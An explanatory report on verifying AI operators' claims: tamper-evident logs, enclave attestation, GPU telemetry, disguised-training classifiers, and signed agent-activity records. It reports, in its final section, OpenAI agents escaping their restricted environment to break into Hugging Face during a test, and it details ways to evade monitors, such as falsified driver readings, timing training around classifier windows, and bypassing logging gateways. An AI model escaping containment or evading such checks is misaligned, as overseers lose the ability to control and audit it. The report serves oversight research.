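Nobody can run a secure hash function backwards. An intruder who takes over after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501, but can't recover the earlier keys and so can't forge the earlier codes. The trusted machine still has the first key, so it can compute all the others and check the whole log.

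*Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001) treats this property more generally. Forward security means that stealing today's key does not help anyone attack what earlier keys protected.

Suppose that the machine sends its latest hash to the supervisor every hour on the hour, and that an intruder takes control at 14:40:

| Entries written | Hash chain alone | Hash chain with erased keys |
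|---|---|---|
| Before 14:00 | Supervisor can detect changes | Supervisor can detect changes |
| From 14:00 to 14:40 | Intruder can rewrite them unnoticed | Supervisor can detect changes |
| After 14:40 | Intruder decides what they say | Intruder decides what they say |

Neither method ensures that the entries after 14:40 are true. Schneier and Kelsey state that no security measure can protect entries written after an attacker has taken over. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for logging the actions of AI agents, accepts the same limit.

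The intruder can also delete the entries from 14:00 to 14:40. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) notes that forward security alone doesn't reveal missing entries at the end of a log. An additional code covering the whole log can reveal them. Schneier and Kelsey also end each log with a closing entry, which an intruder can't forge at an earlier point. A missing closing entry doesn't prove tampering, though, because the machine may have crashed.

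*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) shows how an auditor can recover unmodified entries from the beginning of an altered log. This is useful mainly when the machine also writes to storage that nobody can overwrite, since an intruder could otherwise destroy everything.

Schneier and Kelsey generally assume that the logging machine is honest when it starts. That assumption suits a company guarding against intruders better than a supervisor checking on the company. An operator who controls the machine from the beginning can copy the first key before the machine erases it, and then forge any entry. To protect the log from the operator, an enclave would have to create the first key and never release it.

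### When enclave signing exposes an unreported model

An accurate log of one model is no help if customers are using another. Nagaraj therefore places both training and everyday use inside an enclave. The enclave signs hashes of the old weights, the update and the training data. It also signs each output together with *hₜ* and the time, which links the output to a version in the log. This would expose an unreported model under three assumptions:

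- Only the enclave can sign, and it correctly measures the weights it has loaded.
- Every output that the supervisor accepts has the enclave's signature.
- Nothing alters the outputs after they leave the enclave.

The supervisor rejects outputs from a model outside the enclave because they have no valid signature. If the model runs inside the enclave, its outputs have a signature that points to its weights, so the model is no longer unreported.

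The first assumption depends on the hardware and its keys, and Nagaraj treats it as a condition that the proposal can't itself establish. The second depends on who checks the signatures. If the supervisor checks a sample of signed outputs but customers' software doesn't check signatures, an unreported model could still serve those customers.

Nagaraj expects the third assumption to be the most likely to fail in practice. A bank's enclave might sign a credit score of 620, which other software then turns into a loan decision. The signature on the score remains valid whatever that software does, and applicants usually see only the decision. The supervisor would therefore have to test the decisions customers receive as well as the enclave's outputs.

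The signed training record contains no drift figure either. To attest the figure, the measured program would have to run the reference set itself and include δ in the data it signs.

Nagaraj also suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which let an operator prove a statement about secret weights without revealing them. Such a proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. In *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance* (2026), Nagaraj shows that one plausible stability test is worthless, because a system whose weights have grown out of control passes it most easily.

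### Changes that escape the indicator

Half of Nagaraj's paper concerns operators who hide updates, and its main theorem is that some changes will always go undetected. Any test has a smallest divergence that it can distinguish from noise. A model's output probabilities change continuously with its weights, so for any version of the model, a small enough change in the weights will shift the reference answers by less than that amount, and the test will miss it.

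In a simulation, Nagaraj changed the small model's weights in 20 random directions chosen to have little effect on its training error. The test could detect divergences above 0.001. When the weights moved a distance of 0.01, the divergence averaged about 0.0001 and the test missed all 20 changes. At 0.05, the average was about 0.0025 and the test detected all 20. Since the divergence grows with the square of the distance, the test probably starts detecting such changes to this model at a distance of around 0.03.

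Continuity shows only that undetectable changes exist, not that they do any harm, although the theorem's wording suggests more. The undetected changes hardly affect the answers to the reference questions, and a sufficiently small change hardly affects the answer to any other given question either. If the supervisor compares each version with the approved model, such changes also can't add up indefinitely in one of these 20 directions without being detected. Four steps of 0.01 in the same direction would bring the distance to 0.04, which is probably enough for detection.

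Nagaraj measures the gap by the size of the largest undetectable change, called *ε\**. In the paper's example, *ε\** is infinite. The small model in that example calculates a score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities with softmax, a function that depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 2.2 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.9 and 0.1, and so do scores of 1,002.2 and 1,000. The weights can therefore move any distance in certain directions without changing any output. Those changes are harmless, but they make *ε\** useless as a measure of risk.

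The greater danger is a change that alters only answers outside the reference set. If the set contains only questions about loans, a model could give completely different medical advice and still have a divergence of zero. Continuity doesn't rule this out, because the change in the weights can be large.

Nagaraj's simulations can't show this problem. The 80 reference inputs provide 160 independent probabilities, more than enough to determine the behaviour of a model with 24 weights, so if all the reference answers stay the same, every other answer does too. A large language model has billions of weights, so many different models could presumably give the same answers to a few thousand questions. Nagaraj makes a similar counting argument but calls it a heuristic, not a proof.

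The choice of reference questions therefore matters more than how precisely the divergence is calculated. Nagaraj recommends covering the main kinds of input the model receives, with extra questions where mistakes would be serious. The supervisor should keep the second set secret, as auditors do with benchmark questions, and replace it regularly.

No set can include every question, and Nagaraj concludes that continuous telemetry is necessary but has to be combined with periodic inspection of the weights themselves. The paper suggests a formula for the interval:

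```
longest time between inspections = tolerated change / fastest possible hidden drift
```

If hidden drift could move the weights by at most 0.001 a day and the supervisor tolerates a change of 0.03, inspections should be no more than 30 days apart. However, the supervisor has to estimate the rate of hidden drift, and both the rate and the tolerated change are measured by distance between weights, which was a poor guide to behaviour in Nagaraj's own simulation. Nagaraj also suggests using *ε\** as the tolerated change, but *ε\** is infinite for the small model, so under the formula an inspection would never be due.

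The telemetry is more useful for choosing which versions of the model to inspect than for calculating when to inspect. It records when the model changed and by how much, so inspectors can start with the versions around a sudden jump and test them on questions that the reference set left out.

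## GPU usage and health data: NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence

A supervisor could find out whether a company is training a new model by looking at the power draw, temperature and workload of the chips, which data centres already record for maintenance. In December 2025 NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, announced a service that collects such readings from all of a customer's GPUs. It released the service as Fleet Intelligence in 2026, after trials with customers including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN.

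The customer installs a monitoring program on each server. The program sends readings to NVIDIA's cloud, and the customer views them on a dashboard. NVIDIA (2026) calls the program an agent, though it is not an AI agent, and publishes its source code under an open licence. A separate function uses attestation to check each GPU's firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip. The dashboard shows both the readings and the results of the firmware check, but only the firmware check depends on a signature from the GPU.

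### Two routes from the chip to the dashboard

A reading such as power draw passes through several programs on its way out. NVIDIA's *Architecture* gives the route:

1. The driver, which controls the GPU from the server's operating system, obtains the reading.
2. NVML, NVIDIA's library for monitoring GPUs, makes it available to other programs.
3. DCGM, NVIDIA's management software for data centres, collects it.
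4. The host agent takes it from DCGM, works out whether the GPU is healthy, and exports the data, by default once a minute.

None of these steps adds a hardware signature. The agent sends the data over an encrypted connection and identifies itself with a token it received when the customer enrolled the machine. According to NVIDIA's *Usage*, the agent stores this token on the server. The token shows that the sender has the customer's credentials, but an operator with full control of the server could presumably use it to send any numbers.

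The firmware check relies on a private key that NVIDIA fuses into each GPU at manufacture. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* states that software, firmware and the host never have access to this key. The GPU signs measurements of its firmware together with a nonce, and the agent forwards this evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. The service compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA creates when it builds the firmware. NVIDIA runs the check daily or on demand, and the dashboard shows a pass or a fail. The check works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, so older Hopper GPUs send telemetry without it.

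NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything that an attestation result can contain, and NVIDIA separately lists the data that the host agent collects. A comparison of the two lists shows which data have a signature behind them:

| Data | Where the value comes from | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware measurements, nonce | The GPU | The GPU's own key |
| Pass or fail, secure start-up, debugging on or off | NVIDIA's attestation service | NVIDIA's service signs the result |
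| Power, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory use, error counts | Driver, DCGM and host agent | None from the hardware |
| Host name, public IP address | Host agent | None from the hardware |
| Location group ("compute zone") | The customer | None from the hardware |

Both lists include a GPU identifier, so NVIDIA can match a machine's telemetry with its attestation result. But an operator can write a genuine identifier next to a false reading.

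In the IETF's terms, NVIDIA is the endorser, the reference value provider and the verifier. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the attestation service says that the service runs in an attested enclave. NVIDIA also supplies software that lets others check the evidence, although the reference values still come from NVIDIA. A supervisor who distrusts only the data centre's operator may accept this, but a government that also distrusts NVIDIA has no independent source for the reference values.

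### Genuine firmware and a false utilisation figure

A false reading could matter a great deal to a regulator. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them. Fleet Intelligence collects a reading that would help with such checks, the share of time that a GPU's tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI, are active.

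Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 GPUs for 30 days. Each GPU can perform at most 10^15 operations a second, and its tensor cores are active 40% of the time. A rough estimate of the total is:

```
10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 2,592,000 seconds = 1.04 × 10^25
```

This is just above the threshold. If the operator edits the driver to report 30%, the estimate falls below it, to 0.78 × 10^25. The daily check still passes because each GPU runs NVIDIA's genuine firmware and correctly signs the measurements of that firmware. The driver introduces the false number after the reading has left the chip.

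A discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, confirms that the check doesn't cover the driver. A developer had compiled and loaded a modified driver module, and attestation still passed. The reply explained that the GPU measures some firmware that the driver loads onto it, but NVIDIA's attestation does not check the driver directly. The "driver" in the measurement's name therefore refers to this firmware. To detect a modified driver, a verifier would also need attestation from the server's main processor.

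The operator can also change the telemetry without modifying any NVIDIA code. NVIDIA's *Configuration* describes a setting for the address where the agent gets its DCGM data. An operator could change this to the address of a program that returns invented values. Other settings leave out particular readings, lengthen the reporting interval to as much as 24 hours, or switch off attestation. The operator can also stop the agent or remove the machine from the service. A server that never joined the service does not appear on the dashboard.

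These settings suit the service's purpose. A company looking for overheating GPUs has no reason to deceive itself, and it may need to reduce network traffic or leave out readings it doesn't use. The settings become weaknesses only if someone else relies on the dashboard to supervise the company.

### Recognising training from nine readings

Even true readings don't directly show what a GPU is doing. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a program can use them to distinguish training a model from inference (using a finished model) and from work unrelated to AI. They read nine NVML values once a second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the connection to the main processor. Reading these values does not measurably slow the GPU and gives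 no access to the model or its training data. An earlier system, WAVE, used much more detailed measurements, but they increased running time by 1,200% to 5,300%.

The data came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200, with up to eight GPUs at once. Training accounted for 867 runs, and Rahman and Tajdari had disguised 421 of them. Another 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Rahman and Tajdari divided the records into 30-second windows and calculated features for each, such as average power and how regularly the readings rose and fell. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees (here 400), then classified each window as training or not.

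The classifier was right 98.2% of the time on runs left out of its training data. It recognised 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. As with Llama Guard, false alarms outnumber correct flags when the target is rare. If 1% of a data centre's windows are training, about three out of four flags will be false. A large training run lasts for weeks and produces many windows, so a supervisor could wait for a long series of flags before acting. This helps less if the same program that isn't training triggers a false alarm every time it runs.

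The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware. Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on a ninth, and accuracy was above 99% whichever model they left out. But the other GPUs had presumably run many of the same programs. A classifier trained only on a consumer GPU, however, often did worse than chance on data centre chips.

### Disguised training

Operators who want to hide training can change how the GPU behaves, which makes the readings misleading without falsifying them. Rahman and Tajdari tested this over five rounds, each time inventing new disguises to defeat the current classifier, then retraining it on examples of them. One disguise slowed the GPU's clock, another made training imitate cryptocurrency mining, and others mixed training with large amounts of inference.

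To test the classifier on disguises it hadn't seen, the researchers left out each of the 20 families of disguise in turn and trained it on everything else. On average it correctly identified 92.2% of the disguised AI training, though it fell below 90% on five families. For training spread over several GPUs, the figure was at least 99.6%. These results fill a gap, since Ansari had written two months earlier that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion.

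The most effective disguises came in the last round, when the evader could inspect the classifier. The classifier worked with windows of at least five seconds, so in one trick the evader placed four seconds of training across the boundary between two windows, and training took up only 40% of each. In another, the evader ran a copy of the classifier and trained only while the copy put the probability of training below 0.30. Such tricks escaped the previous classifier up to 94% of the time. After retraining on other tricks from the same round, the classifier detected 43% to 87% of the ones it hadn't seen. Only one disguise, which hid LoRA fine-tuning, kept detection below 50%. LoRA trains a small set of additional weights and needs much less computing than training a large model from scratch.

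Rahman and Tajdari expect energy to favour the supervisor in the long run. Training first computes an answer, then works backwards to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the first step. Training on a text therefore takes about three times as much energy as running inference on it, and an evader can spread this energy out but can't eliminate it.

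The argument is weaker if the supervisor doesn't know how much text the GPU processed, because a GPU busy with inference may use as much power as one that is training. An evader can also dilute training with inference. If a batch of inference takes one unit of computing and an equal batch of training takes three, an operator that runs 20 inference batches for every training batch uses 3/23, or 13%, of its computing for training. It would need almost eight times as many chips to train as fast as it could without the inference. Rahman and Tajdari consider this unaffordable for the largest models. But a company with many users has to run the inference anyway, so dilution might cost it far less than the ratio suggests. Their classifier still detected at least 87% of the unseen disguises in the round that included dilution.

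The strong multi-GPU results come from single servers with at most eight GPUs, whereas the largest models train on thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari attribute the results partly to distinctive traffic on NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs. NVLink traffic isn't among the nine readings, so the classifier could have detected it only indirectly, perhaps through changes in power and utilisation.

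### The three missing parts

All of these figures assume that the readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari specify three additions that a supervisor would need before relying on the classifier, and Fleet Intelligence provides none of them for its telemetry:

- **A tamper-resistant way to read the counters.** The monitor has to get the values from a source that the operator can't alter, such as an attested enclave at the boundary of the GPU's firmware. Fleet Intelligence gets them through the host's driver.
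- **A signed telemetry channel.** A key in the hardware has to sign the readings together with a nonce. Fleet Intelligence relies on an encrypted connection and a token stored on the host.
- **Secure start-up of the monitor.** Attestation has to cover the monitoring program, the code that calculates the features, and the classifier's weights. Otherwise the operator could install a classifier that labels everything as inference. The source code of NVIDIA's agent is public, but the GPU's attestation doesn't show which version is running.

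The signed channel would be of little use without the first part. If a key in the GPU signed whatever the driver returned, the system would have the same flaw as Nikon's camera, which signed images that had not come straight from its sensor.

A cloud provider that supervises its own tenants might need less if, as Rahman and Tajdari assume, a tenant controls only ordinary programs and the provider controls the operating system, but providers don't always rent out GPUs this way. In the pass-through arrangement that NVIDIA describes in a white paper on its Hopper and Blackwell chips, the tenant's virtual machine has exclusive use of the GPU and runs the driver. A tenant who controls the virtual machine could alter the readings before the provider receives them, so the provider would have to obtain its data another way, for example through the server's separate management processor.

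Ansari compares three designs for counting operations on the chip. The cheapest reuses the performance counters that GPUs already contain. Ansari considers it the weakest against a dishonest operator, because firmware can access these counters, which were designed for debugging. The second distributes about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, and each block uses up part of a licensed allowance as the chip works. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an NVIDIA H100. The third puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors all instructions and data entering or leaving the AI chip. This design is easier to protect physically, but it creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

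Ansari's study rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware by how close they are to use, and puts on-chip counting in the second-lowest of four categories, "requires R&D". It cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the feature. On that estimate, work begun in 2026 would produce wide coverage between 2031 and 2034. For treaties, Ansari proposes hardware that makes tampering evident rather than impossible, like the seals and cameras nuclear inspectors use.

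### Counters and confidential computing

Attestation from the main processor could cover the driver and the host agent if both ran in an enclave connected to the GPU. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode provides such a connection, but it also disables performance counters. NVIDIA explains in the white paper that someone reading the counters could infer what the GPU is doing, and so learn about the protected work through a side channel. According to ACM Queue, the hardware enforces this restriction.

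The restriction applies to the counters developers use to profile their programs. It probably covers tensor-core activity, which the earlier estimate used and which NVIDIA describes as a profiling measurement. Power and temperature seem more likely to remain available, because NVIDIA says its management connections still provide anonymous data about the card's health. The classifier might therefore keep some of its inputs, but a regulator estimating the number of operations would lose a more direct measurement.

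A development mode called CC-DevTools leaves the encryption on and makes the counters available again. The attestation report shows when this mode is active, so a supervisor could require the mode. But the company would have to accept the side channel that the normal mode prevents. A customer who pays for confidential computing to hide a model from its cloud provider is unlikely to agree.

The current Fleet Intelligence service does not resolve the conflict. NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* restricts the service's firmware attestation to systems not in confidential-computing mode. NVIDIA offers separate attestation for confidential systems, but the resulting claims don't include usage figures either.

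GPU usage can be measured without giving up as much secrecy. A daily total of operations reveals much less than readings taken every second, which can show how a computation's activity changes over time. A future GPU could add up its counters internally and sign only the total, without giving the host access to the individual readings. Competitors could still learn something from the total about the size of a company's training runs, so the company might want only the regulator to see it. The total would also have to come from circuits that the host can't reset.

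### Estimating a chip's location from its response time

US officials would use chip attestation differently, to find out whether exported chips have reached countries that are not allowed to have them. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, whose original text would require location verification for export-controlled AI chips but leave the choice of technique open. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location features on advanced chips.

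One technique measures how long a chip takes to answer. A server at a known place sends the chip a nonce, the chip signs it with its private key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message has to go there and back:

```
distance ≤ 300 km × (response time − shortest signing time) / 2
```

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 4 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the true distance is probably below 400 kilometres.

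The operator can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. A fast reply therefore proves that the key is nearby, but a slow one proves very little because a busy network also causes delay. The method needs many servers close to the chips, and it works poorly near borders. If a chip takes 100 milliseconds to sign and the server doesn't subtract this time, the distance limit grows by 15,000 kilometres, which makes it almost useless. The method also locates only the key, so a thief who extracts the key from a smuggled chip can answer from an approved country.

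Fleet Intelligence uses a much simpler method to locate machines. It groups them into zones, but new machines start without a zone and the customer assigns one, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*. This contradicts a Tom's Hardware report that the grouping lets the software detect the physical location of NVIDIA hardware. The agent also reports the server's public IP address, which often indicates a country, but the operator controls the agent and can send its traffic through a proxy elsewhere. NVIDIA's list of collected data does not include response times.

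### Voluntary monitoring and public data

NVIDIA presents the service as optional. The customer installs the agent, which can read data but cannot change the GPU's settings. Anyone can inspect the agent's source code to check what it collects and whether it tries to change anything. NVIDIA also states that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors", but inspecting the agent's code can't confirm this because the claim concerns the hardware and its firmware.

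Tom's Hardware noted that an optional service may do little against smugglers, who can decline to install it. A regulator or a cloud contract could make enrolment compulsory, but the operator would still control the driver and the settings. Compulsory use would also change what customers have agreed to. They now share the data to keep their machines running, and might object if a government used it to restrict them.

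Public research on GPU telemetry can proceed before tamper-resistant chips are available. Rahman and Tajdari's entire dataset covers about 117 GPU-hours, which a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would use in 42 seconds. AI companies have data from large training runs but little reason to publish it with labels that explain each job. Publicly funded computing centres are in a better position to publish such data. The Swiss supercomputer Alps, for example, has more than 10,000 NVIDIA GPUs and trained Apertus, a language model whose weights and training data are public, so its telemetry would reveal fewer secrets than a private company's. Such a centre could also deliberately disguise some training runs and let other researchers try to find them.

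Publishing a classifier also helps evaders, as the last round of Rahman and Tajdari's experiment showed. They still invite others to attack theirs, because each published trick can go into the next version's training data. A supervisor could use the public data and methods but keep its own classifier secret and retrain it regularly. The organisations that volunteer telemetry would mostly be ones that nobody suspects, and some companies might offer it as a substitute for real checks. Public data can still show how often a classifier raises false alarms on real clusters, which a regulator would need to know before accusing anyone of hidden training.

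## Signed records of agent activity: TRACE, AIREP and OVERT

An AI agent acts through tools. To pay an invoice, for example, it might send a request to a bank's payment service. GPU readings don't show which requests an agent sent, and the company that runs the agent controls its log. TRACE, AIREP and OVERT are specifications for signed records of agent activity that outsiders could check.

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) has the most industry support. OPAQUE, which sells technology for running AI in enclaves, presented it in June 2026. On 25 August the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced that it would take over the specification's governance. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, helped develop it. AMD and Intel make processors that TRACE relies on, so they have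 a commercial interest in its success. The announcement also named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE later removed all mentions of the coalition from their statements.

### From a tool call to a TRACE record

The open-source program cMCP produces TRACE records. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common format for requests from AI agents to tools. As AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026) explains, the agent sends its requests to a gateway, which checks each one against the operator's rules, such as a ban on payments above €1,000. The gateway allows the request, blocks it or blanks out part of it, and adds the decision to a hash chain. At the end of the session, the gateway signs a record with a key that never leaves the enclave. The operator can also have it sign a record for every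 call.

AgenTrust's *TRACE v0.1* (2026) gives a sample record for a payments agent. If a gateway like cMCP wrote this record, its main fields would rest on the following:

| Field | Value in the sample | What backs it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | AMD SEV-SNP, with a code measurement | The processor's signature |
| Policy | Hash of the rules, mode "enforce" | Software in the enclave supplies the hash and the processor signs it |
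| Tool calls | Three calls, with a hash of the transcript | Software in the enclave |
| Data class | "Confidential" | Software in the enclave |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a hash of its weights | Software in the enclave, which copies the hash from elsewhere |
| Build | Made with a GitHub build tool | The build service |
| Verdict | "Affirming" | A verifier named in the record |

The processor itself determines only the code measurement. The gateway produces the policy measurement by hashing its installed code, rules and settings at startup, then writes the result to a field of the attestation report that software can fill in freely. The processor signs that field without checking it, so a modified gateway could insert the hash of the approved version. The code measurement would expose the change only if it covered the gateway's program, which depends on how the operator built the virtual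 machine.

A supervisor should also check which mode cMCP's gateway was in, because a record could contain the hash of a strict policy even though the gateway never blocked anything. In "enforcing" mode the gateway blocks forbidden requests. In "advisory" mode it logs them and lets them through, and in "silent" mode it lets them through without logging them.

The processor doesn't monitor the tool calls, so the count of three, like the flag rate in the earlier worked example, is only as credible as the code that produced it. By default, cMCP accepts a hardware report up to 24 hours old, whereas MITRE's framework repeats its runtime checks every minute. An intruder who exploited a bug in the running gateway could write false entries for the rest of that period and sign them with the genuine key.

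The other fields are weaker. A signature doesn't show that somebody correctly classified the data as "Confidential". Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so a customer running the payments agent couldn't hash them. The hash would have to come from Anthropic, but the sample contains no Anthropic signature to confirm it. The sample's timestamp corresponds to 23 June 2025, a year before the date in its log entry. This is presumably a mistake in the example, but a signature check wouldn't detect it.

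The verdict depends on which verifier issues it. In *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, Siddique (2026) expects the record format to stay open while companies charge to vouch for records. Siddique, who leads TRACE and is OPAQUE's chief platform officer, concedes that this arrangement could again concentrate trust in a few firms. A supervisor who distrusts the operator's choice of verifier could check the hardware evidence directly.

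### Software mode and tests

The gateway can also run without an enclave, but then its signature is not backed by hardware. *Hardware-attested MCP runtime* (2026) describes the June version, which fell back to software when automatic detection found no suitable hardware. The current version will not start without such hardware unless the operator has turned on development mode.

Outside Microsoft's Azure cloud, the gateway's automatic detection checks for a TPM before AMD's or Intel's enclave technology and uses whichever it finds first. AgenTrust rates the assurance from a TPM as "medium" and from the enclaves as "high", so an operator whose machine has both would get the weaker evidence by default.

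Siddique says that by July the team had tested its AMD verifier on a genuine report from an Azure virtual machine and its Intel verifier on one from Google's cloud, but had not yet tested its TPM verifier this way. These tests show that the AMD and Intel verifiers can handle real evidence, but they don't measure how well the gateway resists attack. The Linux Foundation also cites nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks. Automated systems often download the same package many times, so this figure doesn't show how many organisations use TRACE.

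### What happens beyond the gateway

OPAQUE (2026) quotes its chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, as saying that companies can "prove what they actually did", where "they" refers to the companies' AI models and agents. Siddique describes a narrower record, which covers the tools the agent called, the policy decision on each call, and the rules the gateway had loaded. If the agent asks a bank to pay €500 and the gateway allows it, the bank might still reject the payment, make it twice, or return a false confirmation. The record of the gateway's decision would be the same in each case because the bank's server is outside the enclave. Attestation of the tool server is planned for a later phase.

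Permitted actions can also be harmful in combination. Microsoft gives an example in the documentation for a related open-source toolkit, which Siddique created. An agent allowed to read a database and send messages can read the customer list and post it in a public channel. The toolkit's log records what the agent attempted but not the outcome. A TRACE record could likewise list both actions as allowed, with every signature valid.

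TRACE doesn't record the model's internal reasoning or protect the enclave against side-channel attacks. Mboizi (2026), in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents*, adds that a record doesn't prove that the model's decisions were correct, safe or legal.

### AIREP's four kinds of record

AIREP goes further than TRACE in separating what somebody decided from what happened afterwards. Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, an independent researcher's proposal, defines four kinds of record. If a company decides to stop an agent that is sending suspicious payments, they would be:

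- **Decision:** the monitoring system orders the agent to stop.
- **Control:** the sender reports that it sent the order, or the receiver reports that the order arrived.
- **Execution:** the program that should stop the agent reports that it did so, that it failed, or that something suppressed the action.
- **Effect:** an observer reports the resulting state, and states whether it is independent of the program that acted.

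An ordinary log might record only "agent stopped". With AIREP, a supervisor could see that the order to stop went out but that there is no record that it arrived. The checking program reports that record as missing and does not treat the gap as success or as proof of failure. Control and Execution records also contain hashes of the authorised and executed actions. If someone authorised a payment of €500 and the system paid €5,000, the hashes would differ.

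Each record can reach one of three assurance classes. The lowest, Core, requires a consistent format and consistent hashes, which a forger could also produce. An Authenticated record has a signature from a key that the verifier accepted in advance. A Witnessed record also needs an independent party's signature on the latest hash in the chain, the number of records and the time, so that the operator can't remove records from the end without being detected.

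None of the classes shows that the reported event took place. Abak leaves hardware attestation outside the core specification, so an operator who holds the signing key can sign a false report of any kind. A witness would confirm that the report was in the chain at a certain time, but not that it was true.

The records can refer to inputs and outputs by their hashes, which keeps the text out of the record but may not keep it secret. If an output can only be "approve" or "reject", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. A six-digit customer number takes at most a million guesses. Mixing a secret random value into the hash would prevent such guessing, but Abak warns against doing so in the standard fields because it would change what their hashes mean.

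In AIREP's own tests, all 54 commands in the release check succeeded. Two outside developers have tried the format. Joel Hillier of Certisyn wrote a verifier for the current version, and its results matched the expected ones in 17 of 18 cases. Abak attributes the other case to an error in the expected result. Hillier had received the expected results with the test files, so the test was not blind. Emek Can Doğru wrote a program that creates records for an earlier version. So nobody outside the project has shown that independently written programs can exchange records in the current version. Abak hasn't measured speed or storage, which would matter to a company making millions of decisions a day.

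### OVERT and independent attesters

*Observable Verification Evidence for Runtime Trust* (OVERT), published in March 2026, requires attestation by someone other than the operator. It grades the evidence on four assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. Protected content stays with the operator, and only hashes and signed receipts are shared.

Keeping the content private limits what the outside attester can judge. If a filter classifies a harmful answer as safe, an attester that receives only the answer's hash can confirm the receipt but can't reclassify the answer. To do so, the attester would need its own software inside the operator's systems, and the supervisor would then have to ask who controls the machine running that software.

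OVERT also covers measured rates, which are closer to a risk indicator than a list of individual events is. It requires a safety claim to include the sample size and a confidence interval, and auditors must be able to reproduce the method. If a classifier flagged 200 requests in a fair sample of 50,000, the 95% interval would run from about 0.35% to 0.46%. This interval accounts for chance variation in the sample but not for the classifier's mistakes.

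The three specifications compare as follows:

| | TRACE | AIREP | OVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The gateway signs the record and the processor signs the hardware report | The producer of the record, plus a witness in the highest class | An attester independent of the operator |
| What outsiders receive | Tool names, data classes, decisions and hashes | Descriptions of events, with hashes of inputs and outputs | Hashes and signed receipts |
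| What a valid record leaves unproved | What the tool did with the request | Whether the reported event happened | Whether a filter judged the content correctly |

### A hash tree of four records

An operator may still want to delete or change an embarrassing record after signing it. TRACE's answer is a public transparency log, although Siddique described the connection to it as unfinished in July. Such logs usually arrange their entries in a hash tree. With four records, A to D, the tree looks like this:

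```
a = Hash(A)      b = Hash(B)      c = Hash(C)      d = Hash(D)
ab = Hash(a, b)                   cd = Hash(c, d)
root = Hash(ab, cd)
```

The log signs the root and publishes it. Suppose record C shows a forbidden payment that went through because the gateway was in advisory mode. If the operator changes C, then *c*, *cd* and the recomputed root all change, and the root no longer matches the published one. If the operator deletes C, the remaining three records give Hash(*ab*, *d*), which doesn't match the published root either.

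An auditor can confirm that C is in the log without downloading the other records. The log supplies *d* and *ab*. The auditor hashes C, combines the result with *d* to get *cd*, and combines that with *ab* to get the root. For a log of a million records, the auditor needs about 20 hashes from the log, because each additional hash doubles the number of records the tree can hold. With a simple hash chain, the auditor would have to work through every later entry.

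The log's operator must also show that old records haven't been rewritten as the log grows. When records E and F arrive, the log hashes them into *ef*, and the new root becomes Hash(*root*, *ef*). An auditor who kept the old root can ask for *ef* and check that the same calculation gives the new root. If the operator had since dropped C, they couldn't supply an *ef* that passed this check without breaking the hash function.

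All of this requires someone to keep the old roots and compare them. A dishonest log operator could show one root to the regulator and another to the company's customers, each with a valid signature. Abak notes that AIREP's witnesses could cheat in the same way, and that observers would have to compare what they received. One design for agent logs, published as a draft on the IETF's website, has several independent witnesses countersign each root.

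### Calls that never enter the log

Now suppose the agent makes a fifth payment through a connection that bypasses the gateway. The gateway doesn't receive the request, so it sends only four records to the log. The root is correct for those four, every inclusion proof succeeds, and no later check will fail, because nobody has deleted or changed any of the records.

Another draft on the IETF's website describes a scheme for recording the actions of AI agents. The operator captures, redacts and signs the events before an independent log receives them. This leaves a gap, because the log cannot record an event it never receives. Khare, who develops a tool for recording agents' sessions, says the same of recording methods in general.

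OPAQUE's own argument for TRACE illustrates the problem. The company cites the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026. By OPAQUE's account, the agents had found an unexpected path out of their restricted environment. A gateway could have accurately logged their permitted requests and still missed the attack.

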